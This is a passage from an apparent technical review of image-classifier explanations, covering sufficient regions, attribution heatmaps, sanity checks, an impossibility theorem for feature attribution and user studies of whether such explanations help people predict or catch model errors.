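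The network never had the right class among its top five for a room cut-out, although people were right for 84% to 94% of the same cut-outs. A part can therefore be highly informative to people without being sufficient for the model, even when it comes from an explanation of that model, because the top 5% of a graded map need not be a sufficient region. The result doesn't show that people are better at the task in general, since they answered a yes-or-no question while the network chose from 365 options. The black fill may also have distorted the network's output.

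By contrast, the CIFAR-10 pixels were sufficient for the model but nearly useless to people. When a person can name the object from a region, this therefore shows only that the region is informative to that person. Even if the region is also sufficient for the model, the person and the model may rely on different properties of it. For example, one may use the shape of a lighthouse and the other its stripes.

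Some reasons for identifying an object also cannot be isolated in a small region of the image. In Schuessler and Weiß's pilot, one participant mistook a bottle opener for a key and circled almost the whole object, because the identification depended on how its parts were arranged.

### What recognisable regions can cost

Designers can make regions easier to recognise by penalising ragged masks, building regions from larger units such as segments, or tidying the result afterwards. Some evidence suggests that this works. Müller and colleagues describe a 2021 comparison of four methods in which people classified images more accurately from connected regions than from scattered pixels. The methods ranked differently on automated measures of how well they reflected the model.

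A connected region may include parts the model does not need, like the bodywork between the two wheels of a bus. A person may recognise the object from such a part and then assume the model used it too. Tidying the region afterwards can also add or remove pixels that affect the model's output. Schuessler and Weiß, for example, smoothed the rough edges of LIME's regions by hand.

Carter and colleagues object to methods that favour regions people expect. If a model relies on meaningless specks, a faithful explanation should show the specks, and a neat region would make the model look more sensible than it is. Dawoud and colleagues are similarly concerned that showing only the most relevant 10% to 15% of an image could hide a model's reliance on an irrelevant feature elsewhere.

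This objection is strongest if the specks are patterns the model uses. If they are artefacts of masking, excluding them with a smoothness rule can make the explanation more faithful. Regions that people recognise can also be easier for the model to classify. For the lighthouses and windmills, the network's average confidence in the correct class was 0.238 with the parts people had drawn, 0.161 with XRAI's and 0.046 with Grad-CAM's. It was only 0.047 with the parts from eye tracking, although people recognised these as easily as the drawn ones. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble with the separate blobs from eye tracking.

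A user can check how much a smoothness rule changes an explanation by searching with and without the rule, keeping the fill and required confidence the same. If the region found without the rule is much smaller or lies elsewhere, the region found with it is not the only sufficient evidence. Hiding only the region found without the rule can then help show whether those pixels matter when the rest of the photograph is visible, although the fill or redundant evidence may affect the result.

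## Which conclusions about the model does each kind support?

A user can draw a false conclusion from a correctly computed explanation if the conclusion concerns something the explanation did not measure. For the peacock, integrated gradients supports the conclusion that the head accounts for 0.45 of the 0.9 rise in confidence along the straight path from a black image to this photograph. Users more often want to know whether the output would change if the head were a little darker, or whether the model relies on the wrong evidence.

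Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, so a heatmap should always come with its baseline and other choices. Reporting these choices makes clear what a value means, but doesn't make the value sufficient to answer every question about the model. There is a proof that values from one large family of methods can't be sufficient for this.

### The impossibility theorem

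*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, under four premises, many graded maps can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near an image.

1. The method is complete, so its values sum to the change in output from the baseline.
2. The method is linear, so the map for a sum of models is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, meet both of these premises.
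3. The model comes from a rich class, whose members can behave one way close to the image and another way further from it. Neural networks easily qualify.
4. The question is local. It asks how the output responds when a pixel changes slightly, and the baseline lies outside that small range.

Suppose a pixel affects the output only through a function of its own, $f_i$, which the model adds to the contributions of the other pixels. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline then both give the pixel

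$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$$

This value depends on the function at two points, the actual brightness $x_i$ and the baseline $x'_i$. The function can take any values between them, including right next to $x_i$. The table shows three invented models for a pixel with a brightness of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.6 | Gradient at 0.5 | Attribution value |
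|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rises steadily | 0 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| B: rises to 0.8 at brightness 0.4, then falls | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −2 | 0.6 |
| C: rises to 0.6 at brightness 0.4, then stays flat | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Brightening the pixel raises the output of model A, lowers that of model B and does nothing to that of model C, but the pixel's value is 0.6 in all three maps. Any rule for predicting from the map whether brightening would raise the output will give "yes" for a value of 0.6 with some probability $p$. It is then right about model A with probability $p$ and about model B with probability $1-p$. Its sensitivity (the chance of a correct "yes") and specificity (the chance of a correct "no") therefore sum to 1, as they would for a coin toss. The theorem extends this result to images with many pixels and to every complete and linear method.

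This worst-case result shows that the class contains models that no such map can distinguish. It does not show that every trained network is one of them, but the results of the paper's experiments on image data were also close to random.

The theorem does not apply to simpler models. If a model is known to be a weighted sum of its pixels, the slope is the same everywhere, so a value of 0.6 over a brightness difference of 0.5 means a slope of 1.2. The theorem also does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete and directly measures the slope at the image. But that slope describes only very small changes, so saturation, as in model C, can still mislead a user.

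The most general solution is to choose the question first and then run the model on images that test it. For example, to find out what happens at a brightness of 0.6, one can set the pixel to 0.6 and check the output. Larger changes also have to be tested this way, since two of the three classifiers with four patches had identical maps but responded differently when a patch was hidden.

### Randomising the weights

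The theorem applies even to correctly computed values. In practice, a method's maps may also fail to reflect the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map of what the network learned should change a great deal.

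Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, produced almost the same picture with both. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. Such a map doesn't help debug the network, though it can look convincing because it follows the outline of the object.

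The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the map keeps its signs. In the map for a photograph of a junco, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The ranking of the magnitudes also stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost at once. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so shapes from the photograph appear in the map whatever the network has learned.

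Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as positive evidence.

Later work has weakened the weight test as a way to rank methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights. One possible reason it gives is that randomising the weights makes a network less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. If so, a map could pass the test partly because it became noisier.

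Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that noise does well on the test. A common way to compare the maps from before and after is structural similarity, which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much the values vary within each map, $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how much the two maps vary together, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have $\sigma_{AB} = 0$ on average. If each variance is 0.05 and $C$ is 0.001, the factor is about 0.01. The maps then count as almost completely different, so pure noise gets a nearly perfect score even though it describes nothing.

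A correct map may also stay similar after some of a model's weights are randomised. If a network's early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot respond to it whatever the later weights are, so the lake should be blank in the maps made before and after the later layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues found this pattern when they kept the early layers of a VGG-16 network and randomised the rest. In a ResNet-34, connections that copy signals past a layer kept the class scores strongly correlated with the originals even after that layer's weights were randomised, so a faithful map should change little too.

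Guided backpropagation fails the weight test, but it did better than gradients and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the highlighted areas and recorded the effect on the output. The weight test is still useful as a warning, because a map that stays the same when the output has changed completely cannot explain that output. However, passing the test is weak evidence that a map is right, and a better score does not mean a better method.

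### Planting a feature

A stricter test makes the model rely on a known part of the image and checks whether the map marks it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) labelled photographs of two similar bird species by coin toss, so the birds gave no information about the label. They then altered part of every photograph with one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring an area or shifting its hue. A network could be accurate only by using the alteration, whereas with the true species labels it could have ignored the alteration and used the bird.

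Of 100 networks trained in this way, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. Nearly all the attribution in their maps should fall within the altered area $F$, so the test measures

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP all failed to consistently place close to 100% of their attribution in the altered area. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when that area covered 40% of the image. A random map would have scored 40%.

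The maps were often better at marking a watermark than at marking the place where one was missing. A network that outputs "common tern" because there is no watermark relies on that empty spot, but the spot looks like ordinary background. The maps also did not reliably mark subtle alterations, which people most need help finding. Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers train a model that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it, before applying the method to the real model.

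A highlight on the background can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose one pixel records an object's brightness plus the lighting in the room, and another records only the lighting. A model can subtract the second pixel from the first to recover the object's brightness. The lighting pixel alone carries no information about the class, but it gets a large value because the model uses it in the subtraction. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A user who saw the highlight might conclude that the model had learned a false link between the background and the class, when it was using the background to correct for the lighting.

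### Searching for cues nobody suspects

A test with planted features covers only the features that developers think to plant. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) came across an unplanted cue in a detector meant to tell AI-made product photographs from real ones. The detector scored 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, on photographs of products it had not seen in training. But the real photographs were WebP files and the AI-made ones were JPEG files. When the team converted the AI-made test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254.

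Compression leaves traces all over an image, so a heatmap, which can only mark places, cannot show this cue well. Changing the file format and running the detector again showed that the detector used it. The first repair converted only the AI-made training images and failed, apparently because the retrained detector learned to recognise the conversion. It gave AI-made images in their original format a median probability of only 0.0004 of being AI-made. Giving real and AI-made images the same final encoding largely solved the problem, though other differences in file history remained.

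Kuturin and colleagues then tested 17 kinds of map on two of their detectors. For each map, they blurred the highest-valued areas and measured whether the detector's score fell further than it did for a random map. On the detector from the first repair, which classified 96 of 100 locally edited photographs as real, no map demonstrably outperformed a random one. On the detector trained with identical encoding, 12 of the 17 maps demonstrably did so for edited photographs and 8 for fully generated ones. Neither group included Grad-CAM or its relatives.

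The methods were the same, so the difference came from the detectors. If a detector gives nearly the same output for every image, a map has little to explain, though it may still have bright spots. It therefore makes sense to check that the output varies before reading a map. The ranking of the methods is less certain than the contrast between the detectors, because the final comparison used only blur. On the earlier detector, changing the fill had turned the advantage of the team's own region-based maps into a disadvantage.

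### Absent and rival classes

Vision-language models can score an image against any text, including the name of something that isn't there. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, show maps for "sheep" that highlight the animals in a photograph of a horse and a dog. They trace this to the way the models represent text. CLIP turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and related words have embeddings that point in similar directions. If $a$ and $b$ are the embeddings of "dog" and "sheep", each scaled to length 1, and $\theta$ is the angle between them, then

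$$b = \cos\theta\; a + b_{\perp}$$

where $b_{\perp}$ is the part of "sheep" that has nothing in common with "dog". For a map $V$ that is linear in the text embedding, it follows that

$$V_b = \cos\theta\; V_a + V_{b_{\perp}}$$

With a cosine of 0.6, the map for "sheep" contains the map for "dog" at 60% strength. That cosine is typical. The average over all pairs of ImageNet class names was 0.59, and no pair had a cosine of zero.

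Measurements show this overlap too. On CLIP, CheferCAM's maps for the correct class had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 48.7% with the object, and its maps for an absent class still had 44.9%. LeGrad separated the two better, with 58.7% and 40.9%. Bilgiç and colleagues remove from each text embedding the part it shares with a list of related concepts. This widened the gap mainly by improving the maps for correct classes, whose IoU rose from 48.2% to 51.6% when averaged over nine combinations of model and method. The IoU for absent classes stayed at about 40%.

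Such maps, which Bilgiç and colleagues call hallucinated, may describe the model correctly. CLIP's score is also linear in the text embedding, so a dog can raise the score for "sheep", and a correct map of that score should then mark the dog. The mistake is to conclude that the model found a sheep. Removing the shared part changes the text embedding, so the resulting map is for a different score from the one the user asked about.

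Attribution maps for rival classes can look alike, so they give little evidence of why a model preferred one class to the other. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, give the example of a screwdriver that GoogleNet, a convolutional network, classified as "screwdriver" with a confidence of 0.49, against 0.38 for "syringe". A user who saw only the Grad-CAM map for "screwdriver" could easily take it as a reason to trust the label, although the map for "syringe" was almost identical. When Xie and colleagues subtracted each map from the other, the handle stood out for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe".

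Subtraction works best between classes that compete for the same object. For a photograph with several instruments, a ResNet50 gave "cello" a confidence of 0.839, followed by three plucked instruments and "violin". Xie and colleagues group classes that often appear together among the network's top outputs. They first contrast the groups, which separates the cello from the guitar beside it, and then contrast the classes within each group. The evidence for "cello" over "violin" was the bottom of the instrument's body.

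An attribution map may score poorly because of the model, even when the image contains a competing class. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, made mosaics from two photographs of one class and two of another, then measured how much of a map's positive value fell on the two photographs of the class being explained. The share was much higher for cats and sports cars than for Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs. If the network cannot distinguish the breeds, a faithful map should spread its values over all four dogs. An incorrect map would show the same pattern even if the network could distinguish them, so Fresz and colleagues advise reading such scores alongside the model's accuracy.

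### What a sufficient region supports

A correct sufficient region supports only the conclusion that the model still outputs the same class when those pixels are kept and the rest are replaced by the chosen fill. If the region is also minimal, we can conclude that no smaller region inside it would be sufficient. Users are likely to infer more than this from the cut-out.

A minimal sufficient region does not establish that the model used those pixels when the whole photograph was visible. For example, one program might recognise peacocks by looking for the head and checking the tail only if it finds no head, while another does the reverse. Both output "peacock" for the head alone, the tail alone or the two together. A search could return the head for both, although the second program never looks at the head when the tail is visible. No test that only hides pixels and reads the output can tell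 the programs apart, because their outputs are the same for every mask. Finding out which pixels a model used requires examining its internal workings. *Overinterpretation*, which found that scattered pixels could be sufficient, raised the same doubt about real networks.

Readers may also assume that the model needs the pixels in a minimal sufficient region. This is easier to check, because one more run with only that region hidden shows whether the model needs it when hidden pixels are replaced with that particular fill.

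A sufficient region on an object also does not show what the model took the object to be. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* includes a photograph of a grey fox that the best model of each of five designs classified as a hyena. The sufficient regions lay on the middle and rear of the animal but left out the tail, whose black stripe and tip would help a person identify the fox. In another photograph, a ConvNeXt model and an EVA model had regions of similar size in almost the same place, but one output "television" and the other "home theater".

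Finally, a finding that a region is sufficient applies to one photograph and one model. A peacock's head might not be sufficient in dimmer light or from another angle. For one photograph of a pinwheel, only two of the five best models had regions that shared any pixels. A formal guarantee covers more than one photograph if it holds for any values of the hidden pixels, because it then applies to every image with exactly the region's pixels in the same positions. A claim about peacocks in general needs a sample. If the head is sufficient in 90 of 100 randomly chosen peacock photographs, that is good evidence about photographs of the same sort.

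### What a region's size suggests

In the same comparison of 15 models, misclassified photographs had larger regions in every model, so a region's size might warn of an error. The average rose from 5.2% of the image for correct classifications to 6.5% for errors in the largest EVA transformer, from 7.5% to 12.2% in one ConvNeXt model and from 23.1% to 27.1% in Inception V3. The overall figure of 2.6% given earlier accounts for differences between the models and has a standard error of 0.4%. A small check on a second collection, Caltech-256, gave 3.3%. The paper suggests comparing the size of each new region with those from the same model's earlier correct and incorrect classifications.

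A difference between averages can be well established and still say little about one photograph. Suppose that 14% of a model's outputs are wrong, which is about the average for these 15 models, and that region sizes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10% of the image. If a region exceeds the average for correct outputs by 10% of the image, it is more likely to come from an error by a factor of

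$$\exp\!\left(\frac{10^2 - (10 - 2.6)^2}{2\times 10^2}\right) \approx 1.25$$

The chance that the output is wrong then rises from 14% to about 17%. The signal would be stronger for a model with less varied region sizes or a larger difference, so a user would need to measure both on labelled photographs first.

Region sizes are not directly comparable across models. A region covering 10% of the image would be large for the EVA transformer but small for Inception V3, and EVA's regions were smaller when it was wrong than Inception's were when it was right. Part of this difference may reflect how well each model classifies an image that is mostly fill. The paper suggests that very small regions could be a sign of overfitting, but they could equally come from a model that classifies such images well.

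## How well do people predict and check models with each kind?

A correct explanation may still not help the person looking at it. To test whether it does, researchers ask people a question with a known answer, such as what a classifier will output for a new photograph, and compare the answers of people with and without the explanation.

Such experiments are easy to get wrong because people are very good at naming objects. Someone who ignores the explanation and names the animal in the picture will correctly predict most outputs of an accurate classifier. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* warns that researchers can mistake such scores for an understanding of the network. Better designs include many photographs that the model gets wrong, or ask about altered photographs, where naming the object helps less.

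### Predicting the effect of hiding parts

Shitole and colleagues asked 60 engineering students how hiding parts of a photograph would affect VGGNet. Each question showed two copies of one photograph with different parts hidden, and the students chose the copy that the network was more likely to give the photograph's original label. They answered ten such questions, first without an explanation and then with one. One group saw Grad-CAM maps, another saw I-GOS heatmaps, and the third saw structured attention graphs.

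A structured attention graph has three sufficient regions at the top, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each region branches into copies with one patch removed, then into copies with another patch removed, and so on. A branch ends when the network's confidence falls below 40%. Each picture is shown with the network's confidence. When a student clicked on one of the two answers, the program highlighted the pictures that shared patches with that answer.

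Students with the graph averaged 8.6 correct answers out of ten, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS and 5.3 for Grad-CAM (p < 0.0001 for both). Guessing would average 5. Both heatmap groups did slightly worse than people without an explanation, who averaged about 5.7, but the difference was not significant. The team suspects that the heatmaps made people focus on a single explanation when the network had several.

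A heatmap can fail at this task. Suppose a network recognises a peacock from either its whole head or its whole tail, and the map assigns 0.25 to each half of the head and each half of the tail. One copy of the photograph shows half the head and half the tail, and a second shows only the whole tail. The visible values sum to 0.5 in both, but the network outputs "peacock" only for the second. Someone who knew both sufficient regions could answer correctly, but someone who had been shown only the head would have to guess, because neither copy contains the whole head.

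The team then tested 40 more people to find out which parts of the graph had helped. Half saw the graph without the highlighting, and half saw only the sufficient regions from the top of the graph, with the highlighting. Both groups scored significantly lower than the students with the full graph (p < 0.0001). People with the unhighlighted graph were right about 66% of the time, still significantly more often than people with either heatmap. The team reports no significance test comparing the regions alone with the heatmaps. The experiment therefore shows that a few sufficient regions are less useful than the full graph for this task, but it doesn't show whether they are more useful than a heatmap.

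The reduced copies probably help when neither answer leaves any sufficient region intact. People then can't tell from a list of regions which answer keeps more of the network's confidence, but the graph may contain a similar picture and the network's confidence for it.

The design favoured the graph in two ways. The questions used photographs with several sufficient regions, where a single heatmap is probably weakest. Students could also find the picture in the graph closest to each answer and compare the confidences, without understanding how the network worked in general. People who used an earlier version spent much of their time matching patches. They took 140% longer than people without an explanation and did no better. Even with the final version, students took about 70% longer than with heatmaps. Looking up a similar case is a good way to predict what happens when part of the same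 photograph is hidden, but the high scores are weak evidence that the students could have predicted the network's behaviour on other photographs.

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, set a similar task for people with machine learning experience. Participants predicted whether blurring a rectangle covering 36% of a photograph would change the output of a network that detected trains and buses. They studied 32 examples and then answered 12 questions. They were right 56.9% of the time without explanations and between 58.3% and 65.3% of the time with maps from Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, depending on the method and on whether the maps came with the questions or only with the examples.

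Im and colleagues also used simple rules to draw artificial "oracle" maps, so that most photographs with the same answer had the same pattern of highlighting. A participant who noticed the pattern could have answered most questions correctly. Accuracy was 68.1% when the questions included these maps and 54.2% when only the examples did. Neither figure differed significantly from accuracy without explanations.

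The study was too small to show that the maps were useless. Its confidence intervals extend about 11 percentage points either way, which is what 72 answers would give (six people answering 12 questions each). A difference had to be about 22 points to pass the study's strict threshold for significance. But the oracle result shows that people can miss a simple pattern in a set of maps, since they would otherwise have scored far higher than 68.1%.

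The maps may also have distracted people from a simple rule about the network. If the network had detected no train or bus in the original photograph, blurring did not change its output. Among participants who saw no explanations, 83.3% mentioned this rule, compared with 12.5% of those who saw Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad maps. One participant who saw Grad-CAM maps instead thought the network had trouble with vehicles seen from certain angles.

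### Predicting the output for a new image

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in 14 photographs. For each one, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that was not there in the other three. Half the participants also saw LRP heatmaps of the 12 examples, but nobody saw a heatmap of the photograph they were making a prediction about. Participants earned a bonus of £0.50 for each correct answer.

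Participants who saw heatmaps correctly predicted the network's response to new photographs 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). This is a gain of less than one correct answer per 14 photographs, and participants with heatmaps were still wrong on about two in five.

Whether heatmaps help people seems to depend on the task. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies, describes three experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022) in which people predicted a classifier's outputs. Heatmaps helped when a classifier relied on a misleading feature, and they helped people learn how a classifier distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They did not help people predict when a classifier would confuse two similar species of fox, presumably because the maps for correct and incorrect outputs looked almost identical.

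The same experiments included heatmaps that marked visually prominent areas without using the classifier. People who saw these did worse than people who saw no explanation. So when the real heatmaps helped, it was because they contained information about the model, not merely because they drew attention to part of the photograph.

Real heatmaps can also make people's predictions worse. In a 2020 study by Shen and Huang, people tried to guess which wrong label a classifier had given a photograph. According to the review, heatmaps made them less accurate when the classifier had confused similar-looking things or relied on the background, but had no effect when it had labelled a different object in the photograph.

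HIVE, a 2022 study, had a more favourable result. People saw a photograph with four heatmaps, one for each of four possible classes. The study hid the class names, so people had to choose using the heatmaps. They did better than chance, which shows that the heatmaps contained some useful information. This is a weak test, because it doesn't show that people with heatmaps do better than people who can see the photograph and the class names.

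### Finding a model's faults

The review found the most consistent benefits when people were looking for bugs or hidden biases. In two studies led by Adebayo (2020 and 2022), participants said how strongly they would recommend a classifier for sale. Those with heatmaps were more likely to recommend a normal classifier and less likely to recommend a biased one, though they did not fully reject it.

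In the 2022 study, whether heatmaps helped also depended on what was wrong with the classifier. They helped when it relied on a misleading feature that happened to occur with the class, but not when the training labels were wrong or some of the network's learned weights had been replaced. In those cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and judge the classifier by its outputs. This makes sense because a heatmap shows locations, and wrong training labels need not change which parts of an image a network uses.

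Isolated patches can also reveal that a model relies on the wrong features. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how people trusted Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf and husky classifier less after seeing LIME's explanations. It cautions that the classifier had only two classes and an obvious bias, so the result may not apply to more complex networks. LIME's patches are also not necessarily sufficient regions.

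Im and colleagues asked people to choose between two train and bus detectors, one of which had learned from photographs in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled "train or bus". Participants without explanations made the better choice 67.8% of the time. With SmoothGrad maps, the figure was 80.0% when only the examples had maps and 48.9% when the questions did too. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among those who saw oracle maps, 41.7% described the faulty detector's response to cars, compared with 16.7% of those without explanations, but their choices were not significantly better. So people may be able to describe a fault without being able to use that knowledge to judge individual photographs.

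In interviews that the review describes, AI developers found heatmaps useful for forming and testing ideas about what a model relied on. But after seeing an apparent problem in a few examples, some stopped looking for other problems. A few heatmaps don't show how often a problem occurs, and developers didn't always know what to do about it.

### Accepting or rejecting an output

End users more often need to decide whether one output is right. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 people. About half judged ImageNet photographs, and the others judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each person saw a photograph with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and accepted or rejected the label. They were first shown a definition of the class and three typical photographs of it, so they did not need to know its name already.

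Some participants received no other help. Others saw a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbations map, or a map from an object detector that marked the most prominent object without using the classifier. The extremal perturbations map was a heatmap of the sum of four masks of different sizes. The rest saw the photograph's three nearest neighbours, the training photographs of the predicted class that the network represents most similarly.

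The table shows how often people correctly judged whether a label was right. The images were ordinary photographs, chosen so that half the labels were wrong.

| Help besides the confidence score | ImageNet, label right | ImageNet, label wrong | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong | Dog labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% | 69.1% |
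| Extremal perturbations | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% | 73.3% |
| Object detector | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% | 62.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% | 73.4% |

None of the heatmaps helped people catch wrong labels on ImageNet. On dog images, the maps from Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations made people accept more labels, both right and wrong. With extremal perturbations, people accepted right labels about 4 percentage points more often and wrong labels 9 points more often. Most participants were not dog experts, and a highlight on a dog's body gave them little reason to doubt the breed label.

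The experiment also included photographs with tiny alterations designed to make the network fail. Over all the photographs, accuracy on ImageNet was 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 73.9% with extremal perturbations and 72.1% with the object detector, with no significant differences. The experiment therefore did not show that a map of the classifier's evidence was more useful than a map that ignored the classifier. For dogs, accuracy fell significantly, from 61.7% without an explanation to 56.7% with extremal perturbations and 57.2% with nearest neighbours.

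Grad-CAM looks better when the results are adjusted to the usual mix of ImageNet photographs, in which most labels are right. After this adjustment, people judged 88.8% of the labels correctly with Grad-CAM and 84.8% without it. A simple program that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 55% was correct 80.8% of the time. But the improvement with Grad-CAM probably came mostly from easy, correctly labeled photographs, where people accepted 98.0% of the labels with Grad-CAM and 92.2% without it. Accepting labels more readily raises accuracy when most of them are right, but it doesn't help a user who mainly wants to catch the few that are wrong.

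With the same adjustment for dogs, the program's accuracy was 81.1%. People did worse than the program when they had only the confidence score or a heatmap, but reached 82.9% with nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours can help because they let a user compare the photograph with real members of the predicted class. For example, a user may notice that a bird labelled "lorikeet" lacks the colours of the lorikeets beside it, while a heatmap would only mark the bird.

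Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine learning researchers on ImageNet photographs. The five with Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six with nearest neighbours 76.7%. Eleven people are too few to establish a difference between the methods, but the results don't suggest that expertise makes Grad-CAM a reliable way to catch errors.

Heatmaps can also mislead domain experts. In a 2019 medical study covered by the review, heatmaps improved doctors' diagnoses when the disease was present, but led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images. A highlight can make a harmless detail look like an abnormality.

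### Confidence and trust

Users who are often wrong can still make good decisions if they know which of their answers are uncertain. To test whether students knew this, Shitole and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Students were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers with Grad-CAM and I-GOS, but were more confident in their right answers with the structured attention graph.

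The same pattern appeared in the group that saw only the sufficient regions. These participants were less accurate than those with the full graph, but their confidence gave some indication of which answers were right, possibly because a region gives people something definite to check. The answer is fairly clear when only one copy of the photograph contains the whole region, and people know they are guessing when neither does. This result is some of the best evidence for showing people sufficient regions, though it comes from one small group who saw several regions for each photograph.

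Heatmaps can weaken the link between people's trust and the model's reliability. In a 2023 study by Cau and colleagues, which the review describes, people with heatmaps agreed more with the model's unconfident outputs and less with its confident ones than people without heatmaps did. Maehigashi and colleagues found the same year that well-placed heatmaps led people to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. A network can rely on the right part of a dog and still get the breed wrong, but people seem to assume that a heatmap in the right place means the answer is right.

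Researchers still often measure trust by asking people to rate it. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision saw gradient maps from three versions of a network. They rated how far they trusted each classification and whether the map gave "sufficient information to understand the model's decision". Here "sufficient" describes a student's impression of the explanation, not a property of an image region. Neither rating measures whether a person can predict or check an output, and in the Oregon State team's earlier studies, heatmaps increased trust without improving predictions.

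### How much the choice of method matters

Of the 68 studies in the review, 47 compared showing people heatmaps with showing them no explanation. Of those 47, 55.3% found some benefit, 29.8% found some harm and 70.2% found some null result. The figures sum to more than 100% because one study can find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They count tiny and large effects equally, and only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

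Of the 38 studies in the review with more than one version of a heatmap, 18 found differences in performance between versions, 9 found none, and 11 did not compare them. These counts make the review's conclusion that the choice of heatmap method had surprisingly little effect on performance less obvious.

There are two reasons to accept only a weaker version of the conclusion. Differences between methods were clearest when people had to name an object from a cut-out, where the method determines what they can see, and were less consistent in other tasks. Also, most studies varied the method and few varied the task, so counting the differences within studies overstates the method's importance. The review's stronger finding is that performance depended on whether knowing which parts of the image the model used helped with the task.

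This finding is about heatmaps, and other explanations may be more useful. In 25 studies that compared standard heatmaps with extended versions or other kinds of explanation, heatmaps did worse in 76.0% and better in 16.6%. Some of that gap may reflect who ran the studies, since about half of the publications in the review tested their own technical innovation in a user study. Still, the extensions that helped often added information a heatmap lacks, such as what the model had detected in the highlighted area or how its confidence changed without that area.

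Automatic scores are a poor substitute for testing people. Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with three common scores for how well a heatmap overlaps or locates the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, so the score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbations on both collections. People often judged the label correctly even when the heatmap missed most of the object, presumably because they could see the photograph. The review found that scores meant to measure faithfulness to the model also typically don't match the results of user studies.

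### Heatmaps and single regions on the same task

None of these experiments compares a heatmap with a single minimal sufficient region on the same prediction task. The regions-only group in Shitole and colleagues' study comes closest, but its members saw several regions and could use the highlighting, which the heatmap groups lacked. Nguyen and colleagues used a method that searches for sufficient regions, but turned its results into a heatmap.

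In a 2021 study from the review, people saw the same information either as a heatmap or as a photograph with blur in place of the heatmap's colours, and they performed equally well with both. This suggests that making an explanation look more like a cut-out may not be enough to improve predictions. The study did not test the main advantage of a sufficient region, that someone has run the model on it and knows the output.

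Prabhakaran and colleagues showed each heatmap and its cut-out together, so their recognition study cannot separate the effects of the two. *Bounded logit attention* (2021) found that 62 volunteers clearly preferred its explanations, which select parts of a network's feature map, to Grad-CAM's. In another of its tests, 79% of participants chose the real explanation for a photograph over one taken from a different photograph, and 6% chose the wrong one. But in the pilot study for *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, most participants preferred LRP heatmaps, which follow the contours of objects, to LIME's patches. Participants therefore did not consistently prefer selected regions, and their preferences do not show which kind of explanation leads to better predictions.

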